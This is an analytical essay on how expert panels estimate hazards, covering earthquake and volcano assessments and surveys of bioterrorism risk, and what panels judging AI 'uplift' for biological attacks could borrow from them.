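In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Livermore worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and EPRI for the electricity industry. Livermore's average hazard estimate was often much higher than EPRI's for the same site, although both groups drew on much the same science.

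The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a committee of seven specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to improve the method. It published its guidance as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The members summarised the guidance in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) and concluded that hazard studies commonly disagree more because of how organisers run the panels than because of the science. In the earlier studies, experts had met too little face to face, and some had switched between defending their own model and judging everybody's. Sponsors had chosen the formula for combining the answers in advance, and nobody was clearly responsible for the result.

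Experts with extreme views had caused particular trouble. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity (total destruction) would strike throughout the northeastern United States. Equal weighting gives each expert on a panel of five a fifth of the total weight, so if four put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 10,000 and the fifth says 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 480. The results of two studies could therefore differ greatly because only one had invited such an expert, or because they treated that expert's answer differently.

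### How SSHAC reaches equal weights

In the most demanding kind of SSHAC study, a small team runs the panel and takes responsibility for the combined estimate. The team asks the experts to agree on a probability distribution that represents the views of the whole informed scientific community, rather than to agree about earthquakes themselves. For example, ten seismologists who disagree about whether a fault is active may still agree that roughly a third of their colleagues think it is.

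The panel members act as evaluators and judge all the competing models, including any of their own. If a model needs someone to defend it, the team can invite an outsider to do so before the panel. In the workshops, the team treats a listener as having understood an argument only after the listener has explained it back to the person who made it, whether or not the listener accepts it. Each expert then gives two distributions, one for their own view and one for what they think the wider community believes.

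Equal weights are the usual aim, but Budnitz and colleagues say they make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Seismologists who share training and data are hardly independent, so SSHAC tries to make them equally dependent by giving everyone the same data, models and arguments.

Sharing evidence makes the experts' errors less independent, so averaging removes less of the error. If ten equally good experts make unrelated errors, averaging their answers cuts the expected squared error to a tenth of one expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 55 percent. SSHAC assumes that shared evidence improves each expert's judgement enough to outweigh the loss of independence.

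The team can still reduce an expert's weight. SSHAC defines an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. The team asks the panel how many specialists would share the view. If the panel says one in a hundred, the team can give the view 1 percent of the weight instead of 20. In the example above, this lowers the average from 1 in 480 to about 1 in 5,000, and the outlier still accounts for half of it.

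This rule doesn't require experts to take a test, but the weight depends on how many people hold a view, which may have little to do with whether it is right. Before the Challenger accident, a NASA panel made up mostly of managers could have classed the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as the outlier. The engineers had data on failed rockets, but the managers would have judged whether those data were solid.

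In 1997, the National Research Council reviewed the SSHAC report, credited it with substantial contributions, and identified its central theme as guidance on eliciting and combining expert opinion. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants to address uncertainty about earthquake shaking through a suitable analysis. About 15 years later, it wrote that the SSHAC guidance had given many hazard studies their framework. The commission's later guidance changed the goal from representing the informed community to representing the range of technically defensible interpretations. The new wording better protects a rare view supported by good arguments, though someone still has to decide which arguments are good.

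Switzerland applied the method to its nuclear power stations in the PEGASOS project, which finished in 2004 and gave its experts equal weight. The hazard estimates were well above earlier Swiss ones. In 2005, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen power station, argued that the procedure had exaggerated the hazard by adding one expert's uncertainty to another's. Members of SSHAC published a defence. Klügel's employer would have had to pay for any strengthening of its plant, which is a reason for caution about his criticism but doesn't refute it. In a follow-up project, the operators took new measurements of the ground beneath the plants, which could settle some of the disagreements that weighting had averaged.

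Researchers also looked at whether they could score the PEGASOS experts against newer observations and use the scores to weight them unequally. Seismologists can attempt this because their instruments record many small earthquakes before a large one occurs.

### Earthquake panels that scored their experts

A series of earthquakes struck New Zealand's Canterbury region from September 2010 and devastated Christchurch in February 2011. The existing national model was likely to underestimate the danger from aftershocks, and engineers needed new figures for rebuilding. In November 2011, GNS Science, the government's earth-science institute, convened 12 specialists from New Zealand and abroad (*Modifications to Seismic Hazard Modelling for Christchurch*, 2012). After presentations on the models, each specialist answered 50 questions. Their answers determined how much weight the final model would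 give to several competing models of short-term, medium-term and long-term earthquake activity.

The organisers scored the experts on calibration questions, and one expert received nearly all the weight. The organisers doubted that the questions represented the real task well enough to justify this. The real task was to choose weights for models, and no model has a true weight that an organiser can look up.

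In later panels, the organisers therefore reduced what the classical model calls the calibration power. They multiply the test statistic by a fraction before converting it into a calibration score:

statistic = 2N × I(s, p) × power

With a power of 0.5, ten questions count as five. Calleo's correction for related questions uses the same arithmetic, but the New Zealand organisers made the adjustment because they weren't sure the questions were relevant. The adjustment is sensible, but no formula turns doubt about relevance into a number, so the organisers are partly choosing the weights themselves.

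The weights on experts probably matter less when the experts are all weighting the same models than they would for an uplift panel. Suppose two models predict yearly hazards of 1 and 2. One expert splits the weight between them 60 to 40, which gives a hazard of 1.4, and another splits it 40 to 60, which gives 1.6. Moving all the weight from the first expert to the second raises the result by only about 14 percent, because both are mixing the same two models. Experts who estimate the chance of an attack directly can differ by much more, because their answers don't have to fall within the range of a shared set of models.

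Weighting can change the result greatly when experts estimate the number themselves, as an example from outside geology shows. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) describes a panel that estimated deaths in Kuwait for a reparations claim after the first Gulf War. The six experts' best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Equal weights gave 82 deaths (90 percent interval 18 to 400), and performance weights gave 35 (16 to 54). The United Nations commission that heard the claim rejected the evidence as "not actual data", so the weighting didn't affect the outcome.

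New Zealand planned to use much the same procedure for its 2022 national hazard model. According to a paper from the New Zealand Geotechnical Society (NZGS), the modellers reserved formal elicitation for the weights on competing models, because a project of that size involves too many small judgements to put each one to a panel. The finished model combined nine ground-shaking models, using weights from the experts.

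Australia also used the classical model for its 2018 national hazard assessment, in which 17 specialists weighed 16 models of earthquake sources and 20 of ground shaking. The estimated hazard was far lower than in previous assessments, partly because scientists had revised the magnitudes of past earthquakes and had better models of shaking. The fall is therefore weak evidence of the effect of scoring the experts.

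The calibration questions may have been more useful as training than as a test. GNS Science's panels usually answer them early in the workshop and see the results before finishing the target questions. Some questions concern the experts' own data, and experts find they remember even simple summaries of it less well than they expected. According to the organisers, experts then widen their ranges.

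Two panels on the same subject fit this account. In November 2016 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake near Kaikōura set off slow movements along the boundary between two tectonic plates, and officials wanted to know whether another large earthquake had become more likely. GNS Science had about a week, which was too short to write calibration questions, and 11 experts gave 90 percent intervals after a two-hour meeting. A year later, 14 experts answered calibration questions first and gave 80 percent intervals, which should have been narrower but were wider than the first panel's. The second panel also had more time, more research and different members, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the training.

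But this training makes the scores less useful for weighting. If experts learn from the calibration questions that they are overconfident and correct for it, their scores reflect how they judged before the correction. An organiser has to decide whether the questions are mainly for improving the experts or for ranking them.

Several times, officials who commissioned the New Zealand panels welcomed the classical model because they thought they could use it to choose whom to ask in future. The organisers explained that the weights applied only to the exercise that produced them, and kept the weights anonymous. An AI company that scored its advisers on one set of questions could easily make the same mistake and treat the scores as a lasting ranking.

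### Hazard maps and later earthquakes

A national hazard map typically shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years. If the map is right, about a tenth of the places should have shaking above their mapped level in that time. A single earthquake is a poor test of the map because it shakes many places at once.

The seismologist Robert Geller pointed out that the deadly Japanese earthquakes since 1979 had struck places shown as relatively safe on Japan's hazard maps. Defenders of such maps answer, correctly, that a low probability isn't zero. But that doesn't account for the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, which had a magnitude of about 9, because the official forecasts for that part of the coast had allowed only for much smaller earthquakes.

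In 2016 Edward Brooks, Seth Stein and Bruce Spencer compared Japan's earthquake hazard maps with about five centuries of recorded shaking. They also tested a map that gave every place the same hazard and maps that shuffled the hazard levels at random. The uniform and shuffled maps did better than the official ones when scored by the share of places where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but the official maps did better when scored by the squared gap between predicted and observed shaking. The official maps contained information about which places shake hardest, but their overall level was off.

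A government committee drew up these maps without using SSHAC's procedure or scoring experts, so the tests don't show which kind of weighting is better. They do show an error that neither kind can correct. If nobody on a panel allows for a magnitude 9 earthquake, the combined estimate will leave it out whatever the weights. Before 2011, some geologists had found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869. A panel that included them could have discussed the evidence, but an equal-weight average would have given their estimates no more weight than anyone else's, and scoring the panel on calibration questions about ordinary earthquakes might not have either.

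The yearly probabilities estimated for nuclear sites are too small to check at any one site, but many sites together give a partial test. Livermore's study covered 69 sites, which gives 2,760 site-years over 40 years. If the sites were independent and a certain level of shaking had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 at each, the chance that no site exceeded it in those 40 years would be 76 percent, compared with 6 percent if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000. Forty years without any site exceeding that level would then favour the lower estimate by about 12 to 1. An uplift panel has no such set of separate sites, because attackers everywhere can use the same AI models.

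### The volcano panel on Montserrat

When a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe became restless in 1976, the authorities evacuated much of the population for several months, but no major eruption followed. Scientists argued in public and later faced severe criticism for their advice. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that this led him and Gordon Woo to propose using the classical model in the next crisis. They wanted officials to receive one set of probabilities that preserved the scientists' uncertainty, instead of competing statements to journalists.

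The next crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano erupted after centuries of quiet on Montserrat, an island of about 12,000 people. In the first weeks the organisers hastily wrote a few calibration questions, meant to test judgement about hazards more than scholarship. One was about the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash), and another was about the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

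Over the following decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the volcano's observatory, and nearly all of them took the test. The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Halving the calibration power reduced the ratio to 174, and cutting the power to a third reduced it to 27. These are very roughly the square root and cube root of the original ratio, as expected when differences in calibration dominate the weights. Aspinall remarks that people who commission panels often find the flatter weights more tolerable. But the flatter weights also made the combined estimate vaguer, because it had to cover more of the experts' extreme values.

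The sponsors of a study of British dams went further. They decided that no expert should count more than 100 times as much as another and, in a second analysis, that at least six of the eleven experts should keep some weight. Most results changed only modestly. Such limits protect a study from a freak score, but they move the classical model back towards equal weights for reasons unrelated to the experts' accuracy.

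Scoring also brought in people whom a conventional committee would have ignored. Local technicians often dealt with the eruption more directly than visiting professors, and they could earn weight through the same test. Experts answered semi-confidentially, which made it easier for them to say what they thought when lives depended on it.

In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the area the authorities had closed. From that December, a formal panel produced risk assessments for the British government, and a successor committee later met about every six months. Aspinall and Wadge describe the procedure in *Risk assessment case history* (2015). The experts considered some 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, and usually gave the probability of each within the next year. A simulation then combined their answers with census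 data to estimate how many people might die. An assessment remained valid only until the next significant event, because its probabilities assumed that the volcano had not changed state.

For example, at a later meeting the panel estimated how likely it was, given current conditions, that a new flow of lava would be the first significant development in the next year. The combined median was 34.1 percent, with a range from 6.3 to 66.1 percent.

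In 1997 the panel also considered an explosion about 100 times as intense as the largest so far. The scientists had found no sign of one on Montserrat in about 30,000 years, and very few anywhere in the Caribbean. Worldwide, roughly 1,500 volcanoes produce about one such eruption every 25 years, so an average volcano has a yearly chance of 1 in 37,500. Many of the scientists thought the risk at Soufrière Hills was below average, because its thick, crystal-rich magma was unlike the kind that usually explodes on that scale. Nobody ruled it out, since any volcano's first very large eruption is unprecedented there. An uplift panel can also reason from a reference class to a particular case, but it will rarely have 1,500 comparable cases to start from.

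Reference classes can also mislead experts. According to the briefing material on how long the eruption would last, 167 similar eruptions had lasted five years on average, and others in the Caribbean had lasted two to four. Lava domes on Montserrat kept growing, with pauses, until February 2010, nearly 15 years after the eruption began. An average of five years doesn't rule out an eruption that long, but an estimate close to the average would have been far too low.

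### How the Montserrat forecasts turned out

The committee's forecasts are among the few from a classical-model panel that analysts have compared with events in large numbers. They used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative value means the baseline did better. Aspinall reports that 84 of 110 forecasts (76 percent) had positive skill. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 had positive skill. Aspinall and Wadge give this as 83 percent, although 61 out of 75 is 81 percent. Of the other 35 forecasts, 23 (66 percent) had positive skill.

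These figures are encouraging, and they come from real forecasts of the events officials cared about, but how impressive they are depends on the baseline. If no new lava appeared, the forecast of 34.1 percent for new lava would have a skill of 0.53 against a baseline of 50 percent, but −1.9 against a baseline of 20 percent. Aspinall and Wadge call their baseline "uninformed", and an uninformed forecast of a rare event can be easy to beat. Counting successes also hides the size of the failures, since forecasts of 1 percent and 45 percent for something that happens each count as one miss.

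Some of the 14 life-critical forecasts that failed to beat the baseline covered important life-threatening scenarios, which Aspinall takes as a sign of caution. Such caution is reasonable when the alternative is more deaths, but it also suggests that the panel's probabilities for the most dangerous events were too high. That would matter to an official comparing them with the risk of hurricanes.

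The scorecard compares the weighted panel with an uninformed forecast, not with the same experts' answers under equal weights, so it can't show whether the weights helped. Good volcanologists with daily measurements might have beaten the uninformed forecast under either scheme. Cooke and colleagues call the classical model a key support for decisions on Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, but they compared the two kinds of weights using calibration questions, not these forecasts.

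It is also hard to tell how much difference the forecasts made. Aspinall and Wadge report that no event on the volcano had surprised the scientists or been larger than their scenarios allowed for, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Several later flows could easily have hurt people if the authorities hadn't restricted access. But the observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and Aspinall and Wadge could link few if any particular decisions directly to the committee.

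### Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei and Whakaari

Panels on the volcanoes near Naples have used the classical model, although no eruption has been available to check their estimates. For one type of explosive eruption of Vesuvius, Aspinall reports estimates of the chance that pyroclastic flows would enter different sectors around the volcano. In three sectors, the median was 94 or 95 percent, with a range from 67 to 99.9. In another, it was 45 percent, with a range from 10 to 84. The experts had seen computer simulations of the flows, so their agreement about the first three sectors may partly reflect those simulations.

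Aspinall lists a rival scoring method called expected relative frequency, which rewards experts whose central estimates are close to the truth, whereas the classical model rewards good ranges. At Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic area west of Naples, researchers mapped where the next eruption might break out and combined the experts' answers under both methods and under equal weights. Officials can use the comparison to see how sensitive the map is to the choice of weights, but they can't determine which map is best because there has been no eruption there since 1538 to check them against.

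The scientists who monitored Whakaari, a volcanic island off New Zealand that was popular with tourists, used unweighted estimates. The organisers of a 2015 workshop on the volcano lacked the time to write suitable calibration questions, and they knew that such questions had made earlier experts uneasy. On 2 December 2019, the monitoring team estimated an 8 to 14 percent chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent in the next four weeks. The lower figure was the median answer, and the higher one was the 84th percentile. The volcano erupted on 9 December, killing 22 people.

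The volcano's record since 2011 implied about a 5 percent chance of an eruption in any four weeks. The team correctly raised this to 8 to 14 percent, 1.6 to 2.7 times as high. The eruption doesn't make that estimate wrong, and on the logarithmic score the team did better by 0.45 to 1.0 than someone who had relied on the record alone.

For several days after the eruption, the team estimated a 40 to 60 percent chance of a second explosion in the next 24 hours. On 16 December, Deligne (2019) reported for New Zealand's monitoring service that an eruption was about 100 times as likely as in early December. No second explosion followed. Four daily forecasts of 40 percent lowered the team's logarithmic score by about 2.0, which more than cancels its earlier advantage. But the daily forecasts all depended on the same judgement about magma near the surface, so they are closer to one mistake than to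 four. Strong tremors gave the team good reason to worry, and recovery teams needed to know the danger before they landed.

Performance weights might have raised or lowered either set of estimates, but one eruption isn't enough to tell which. The case is more useful as a warning that experts' rankings can depend on the period scored. The team's most alarmed members would have ranked highest if scored on the eruption, but the calmest would have done so if scored on the following week.

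### What an uplift panel can borrow

The SSHAC division of roles would suit uplift panels. Employees of an AI company know its model better than anyone, but they have a stake in the result. They could present their evidence as proponents and answer questions, while evaluators without that stake give the estimates. Asking each evaluator for both a personal estimate and one that represents the field's views would also help an official tell an unusual opinion from a common one.

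SSHAC's rule for outliers is harder to apply to an AI uplift panel. It works best when all the experts can see the evidence and check whether it supports an unusual view. On an uplift panel, the expert with the highest estimate may have seen secret intelligence or unpublished tests. The other experts would then find no solid support for the estimate, and the organisers would reduce the weight of the one person who had new information.

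The Montserrat practice of letting an assessment lapse after a significant event makes sense for AI, where the event might be a new model or a failed safeguard. It also makes sense to keep the same method from one meeting to the next, as the committee did from 1997 so that officials could compare results. If an AI company changes its experts, questions and weights each time it releases a model, nobody can tell whether a higher estimate is due to the new model or the new method.

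Experts who estimate AI uplift for unprecedented attacks get less feedback than earthquake and volcano experts. The Montserrat experts could see within a year whether most of their scenarios had happened, then make new estimates for the same volcano. Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes from small ones, because in most regions earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Analysts have no equally dependable rule for estimating the chance of an epidemic from the number of failed plots.

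Attackers also respond to what defenders do. When the authorities on Montserrat closed an area, they protected residents without changing the volcano, so scientists could still score a forecast of a pyroclastic flow. Suppose a panel tells the head porter that students will probably reach the clock by the back staircase, so the porter locks the staircase and the students climb the scaffolding instead. The forecast for the staircase now looks too high and the one for the scaffolding too low, although both may have been right when the panel made them. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking experts to assume specific defences in their estimates, but they can then score only the estimates whose assumptions matched what happened.

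Some parts of an attack do resemble a volcano, in that they don't change in response to risk assessments. A virus in a laboratory dish is one example, and an expert who predicts well how often novices can grow it may keep doing so until the tools change. The volcano panels' record therefore gives some support for scoring experts on technical success rates. It gives much less support for using the same weights on estimates of how many people will try, what they will choose to attack, or how they will respond to security measures.

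## How panels have estimated biological attacks

Experts on biological attacks have mostly given their estimates in surveys that weighted everyone equally. In the two decades since the best-known of these surveys, events have provided very little evidence about which estimates were right.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire on weapons of mass destruction to 132 experts. He published the answers of the 85 who replied in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), warning that the survey wasn't a scientific poll. The experts answered once, without discussion, and the report gave plain averages and medians.

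In response to one question, 79 experts estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent and the average was 32.6 percent. Three experts answered less than 4 percent, and four answered 97 percent or more. It is unclear from the wording whether an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would count.

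No such attack had happened by the time *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) judged the experts to be poor predictors. That judgment is too harsh on most of them, because an expert who gives a 20 percent chance of an attack within a decade also gives an 80 percent chance of no attack.

| Stated chance over ten years | Chance of no attack in ten years | Chance of none in twenty years |
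|---|---|---|
| 20% (the median) | 80% | 64% |
| 32.6% (the average) | 67% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 97% (four experts said this or more) | 3% | 0.1% |

The last column applies the same chance to a second decade, which the survey didn't ask about. If the chance did stay the same, twenty years without an attack would count heavily against the four experts with the highest estimates, but would favour someone who said 1 percent over someone who said 20 percent by only about 1.5 to 1. Dropping the four would lower the ten-year average from 32.6 to about 29 percent. A period without attacks proves little, as Booker and colleagues' own figures for nuclear attacks show. When they combined the experts' ten-year answers with the absence of any attack, the average fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

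The median of Lugar's five-year estimates for a biological attack was 10 percent, which implies a 90 percent chance of no attack in that period. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nonetheless argued that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

A forecast that covers more kinds of attack is easier to refute. Lugar put the combined chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at as much as 70 percent over ten years. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where this figure came from. Multiplying the medians as if the four risks were independent comes close:

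1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6) = 67%

Lugar had warned that the risks weren't independent, so the survey team may not have done it this way. A forecaster who said 70 percent still gave a 30 percent chance of no attack. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) reports that a US commission considered a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction very likely by the end of 2013. The lack of an attack by then counts much more heavily against the commission's forecast if "very likely" meant 95 percent than if it meant 70 percent.

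In Lugar's survey, seven of the 83 answers to the five-year biological question fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with three in the forties and one in the sixties. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts wrote 50, as people often do when they have no idea. If all seven did, they contributed about 4 of the 19.7 percentage points in the average. Asking them for their reasons would have shown whether 50 was their actual estimate.

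Nobody outside Lugar's team can score the individual experts now, because the report lists their names and the pooled answers without showing who gave which answer. Booker and colleagues recommend labeling each person's answers with a code letter. Analysts could then at least check whether the same people gave high estimates on every question.

### Shared interests and shared reading

Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued, including Sam Nunn, the former senator who had worked with him on the law that paid for securing Soviet weapons. Of the 84 experts who answered a question about spending, 66 said their country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and none said it spent too much.

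Booker and colleagues quote two critics who thought such panels would exaggerate the risk. The journalist Carl Bialik argued that a greater risk makes the experts more prominent and helps their funding. The philosopher Michael Huemer suspected that the people most inclined to worry about security threats are the most likely to become security experts. Either effect would push most of the panel in the same direction, so reweighting its members would do little to correct it. But honest experts who thought the danger was large would also want more spending, so their support for it doesn't prove bias.

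Ten years after Lugar's survey, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used the Delphi method on the same subject. The study was prompted by a planned analysis of whether certain biological research could help someone make a weapon. Boddie and colleagues pointed out that such an analysis first needs an estimate of how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse. They described this kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty".

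According to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), independent groups assessing research for potential misuse could plausibly reach radically different conclusions about managing the risk, even after discussing a project and hearing from its researchers. One proposed remedy is to give reviewers a list of considerations that proved crucial in past assessments. This would help a group that had overlooked something, but every group using the list would also share its omissions.

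Experts on plots and experts on laboratories may rarely meet. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, described US intelligence analysts who assess biological threats as having only limited, ad hoc contact with science advisers and virtually none with social scientists. If organisers recruit nine biologists, their agreement about how hard a virus is to grow is informative, but they may agree about how many people want to grow one only because they have read the same articles.

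### Treating attackers' choices as chance

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which could draw on secret intelligence, completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, ranking 28 disease agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing an agent and obtaining it. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path through the tree, then multiplied the result by the harm they had estimated using simulations.

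At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment, and in 2008 it advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee's central objection was that experts had given probabilities for terrorists' decisions as if they were estimating earthquakes, even though terrorists can observe the defences and change their plans. The committee therefore wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

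The head porter's staircase and scaffolding show how much this can matter. Suppose a group of students has a 20 percent chance of reaching the clock by the back staircase and a 10 percent chance by the scaffolding. Experts think 70 percent of groups will take the staircase and 30 percent the scaffolding. The porter is considering a lock that would cut the chance of success on the staircase to 2 percent.

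| How the students choose | Chance of success before the lock | After the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 70% staircase and 30% scaffolding, whatever the porter does | 17% | 4.4% |
| The same, except that half the groups learn of the lock and use the scaffolding | 17% | 7.2% |
| Always the easier route | 20% | 10% |

The lock seems to remove about three-quarters of the risk if the probabilities are fixed, but only half if the students always find the easier route. A porter who relied on the first estimate might buy the lock and leave the scaffolding unguarded.

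The committee proposed several models for working out the attacker's choice. In one, the defender spends money on protection, the attacker sees this and picks the most damaging plan, and the defender responds with what the money bought. The committee accepted that experts could still estimate an attacker's decisions directly, but only if they took account of the defences, the attacker's resources and other relevant facts, which it called a daunting task.

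DHS (2008) had already replied to a draft of the review. It said the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had accepted this was possible. A simpler decision analysis, which DHS ran alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. DHS also objected that the committee's models assume attackers know which choices will do the most harm, when even US government simulations can't always predict that. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since DHS had commissioned the assessment and, as it pointed out, the committee's chairman had been presenting one of the recommended models at conferences.

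DHS's argument holds for an estimate of the risk under present defences, since a good analyst can allow for what terrorists already know. It doesn't hold when an official wants to compare new defences, because the experts gave their probabilities for the present ones. DHS was probably closer to the truth about how much attackers know, and the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last.

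Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, also made a weaker argument. They wrote that experts before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of target and weapon, so multiplying those probabilities would have made the attack look insignificant. But any exact sequence of choices looks improbable in advance. An event tree adds up the probabilities of its branches, so a thousand different plans, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, give about a 10 percent chance that one of them happens.

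The dispute bears directly on uplift, because an AI system could help attackers choose. Suppose the system only tells students which route is easier. Their chance of success rises from 17 to 20 percent before the lock and from 4.4 to 10 percent after it. A panel that estimated only the chances on each route and kept the 70–30 split would report no uplift, because the system hasn't improved those chances. An uplift panel has to question DHS's 2008 assumption that terrorists would lack sophisticated analysis. Its organisers can ask experts which route attackers would choose with the system and without it.

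The committee also objected that DHS had scaled its results to show only how the agents compared with one another, without giving the probabilities behind them. If AI tripled the risk from every agent, results scaled this way wouldn't show the uplift.

After the review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how officials had used this and similar work. Since 2004 DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments. They had directly informed two of the twelve response plans that GAO identified. The planners in those two cases thought the assessments were more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions, which is a weak but relevant standard.

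### Panels that scored their experts

Organisers have tried performance weights on narrower questions close to this field. The database that Cooke and colleagues analysed includes a panel of nine experts who answered ten calibration questions and estimated dose-response curves for bioterror agents. Such a curve shows how a person's chance of falling ill rises with the dose. It belongs to the harm part of a risk model and doesn't depend on what attackers want.

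On held-out questions, performance weights helped that panel more than they helped a terrorism panel with seven experts and ten questions. The database also includes the political violence panel, which had 16 experts and 21 questions. Nearly all the weight in that panel went to one badly calibrated expert.

Cooke and colleagues also rank the panels by the calibration score of their best expert. The dose-response panel comes near the middle, the terrorism panel in the lowest quarter and the political violence panel second from last. Specialists may judge biology better than they judge violent people, but three panels are too few to establish that. The political violence panel also faced a stricter test because it had 21 questions. The other two panels had ten each, so the length of the test doesn't explain the gap between them.

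### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, then the largest survey of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated that chance again under thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities, and under several safeguards.

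The institute recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an association of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24 percent in biosecurity alone, and 17 percent in laboratory biology alone. The main results are medians, so every expert had equal weight.

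| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's restrictions). The law also requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase.

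The superforecasters' results were similar. They had less to gain than the biosecurity specialists from making the danger look large, so professional interest is unlikely to explain the whole fivefold increase. The similarity is weaker evidence that the increase is real, because both groups may have relied on the same reports about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants in its survey expected AI to match the top virologists on a virology test only after 2030. But the institute and the research organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, on long written questions about biological threats. Experts and superforecasters made the same mistake about the virology test,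 so giving either group more weight wouldn't have corrected it.

The mistake also affects the 0.3 percent. Consider an expert who held both median views, 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passed the test by early 2026. The overall figure has to include the worlds in which AI passes:

0.3% ≥ P(AI passes) × 1.5%, so P(AI passes) ≤ 20%

This expert's low overall estimate therefore depended on thinking that AI would probably not pass in time. Once it had passed, the expert needed to raise the estimate to about 1.5 percent to be consistent, unless they had learned something else that lowered the risk.

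A later panel, which forecast the Active Site trial, did not raise its estimate in this way. It also gave a median of 0.3 percent for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and 0.2 percent once its members knew the trial's result. The two panels had different members, and some of the later forecasters may not have known that AI had passed the virologists' test. But the earlier experts may also have answered 1.5 percent because they imagined a world where AI had advanced quickly in every way, while the real world turned out to look much as before. Or they may have raised their figure because a question about a dangerous capability seemed to call for a higher one.

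Organisers can check a panel's conditional estimates without waiting for an epidemic by asking the same people again once a condition has come true and comparing their new estimates with the conditional ones. An expert who said 1.5 percent in advance and says 0.3 percent afterwards should be able to name the new evidence that explains the difference. If most of the panel can't, officials have good reason to distrust its other conditional estimates. Organisers can't tell from this comparison whether 0.3 or 1.5 percent is closer to the truth.

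The survey's figures are much lower than Lugar's. Lugar's 20 percent chance over ten years is about 2.2 percent a year, roughly seven times the 2025 baseline. The gap doesn't necessarily mean experts have become less worried, because Lugar's attack with "numerous fatalities" could be thousands of times smaller than the 2025 survey's epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

### What secrecy hides

Lugar didn't survey officials then serving in the administration, partly because some of the questions were provocative, so the survey left out many of the people with current access to intelligence. DHS's experts could use intelligence, but DHS classified the resulting report as secret, and outsiders saw only the parts it later released. The National Research Council found that the scaling of the DHS results made them impossible to reproduce or check independently.

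Secrecy also makes the absence of major attacks harder to interpret. Twenty years without one could mean that nobody tried, that several groups tried and failed, or that police stopped them. AI that helps people past the technical obstacles may change little if nobody tried, but it could be disastrous if ten groups tried and all of them failed in the laboratory.

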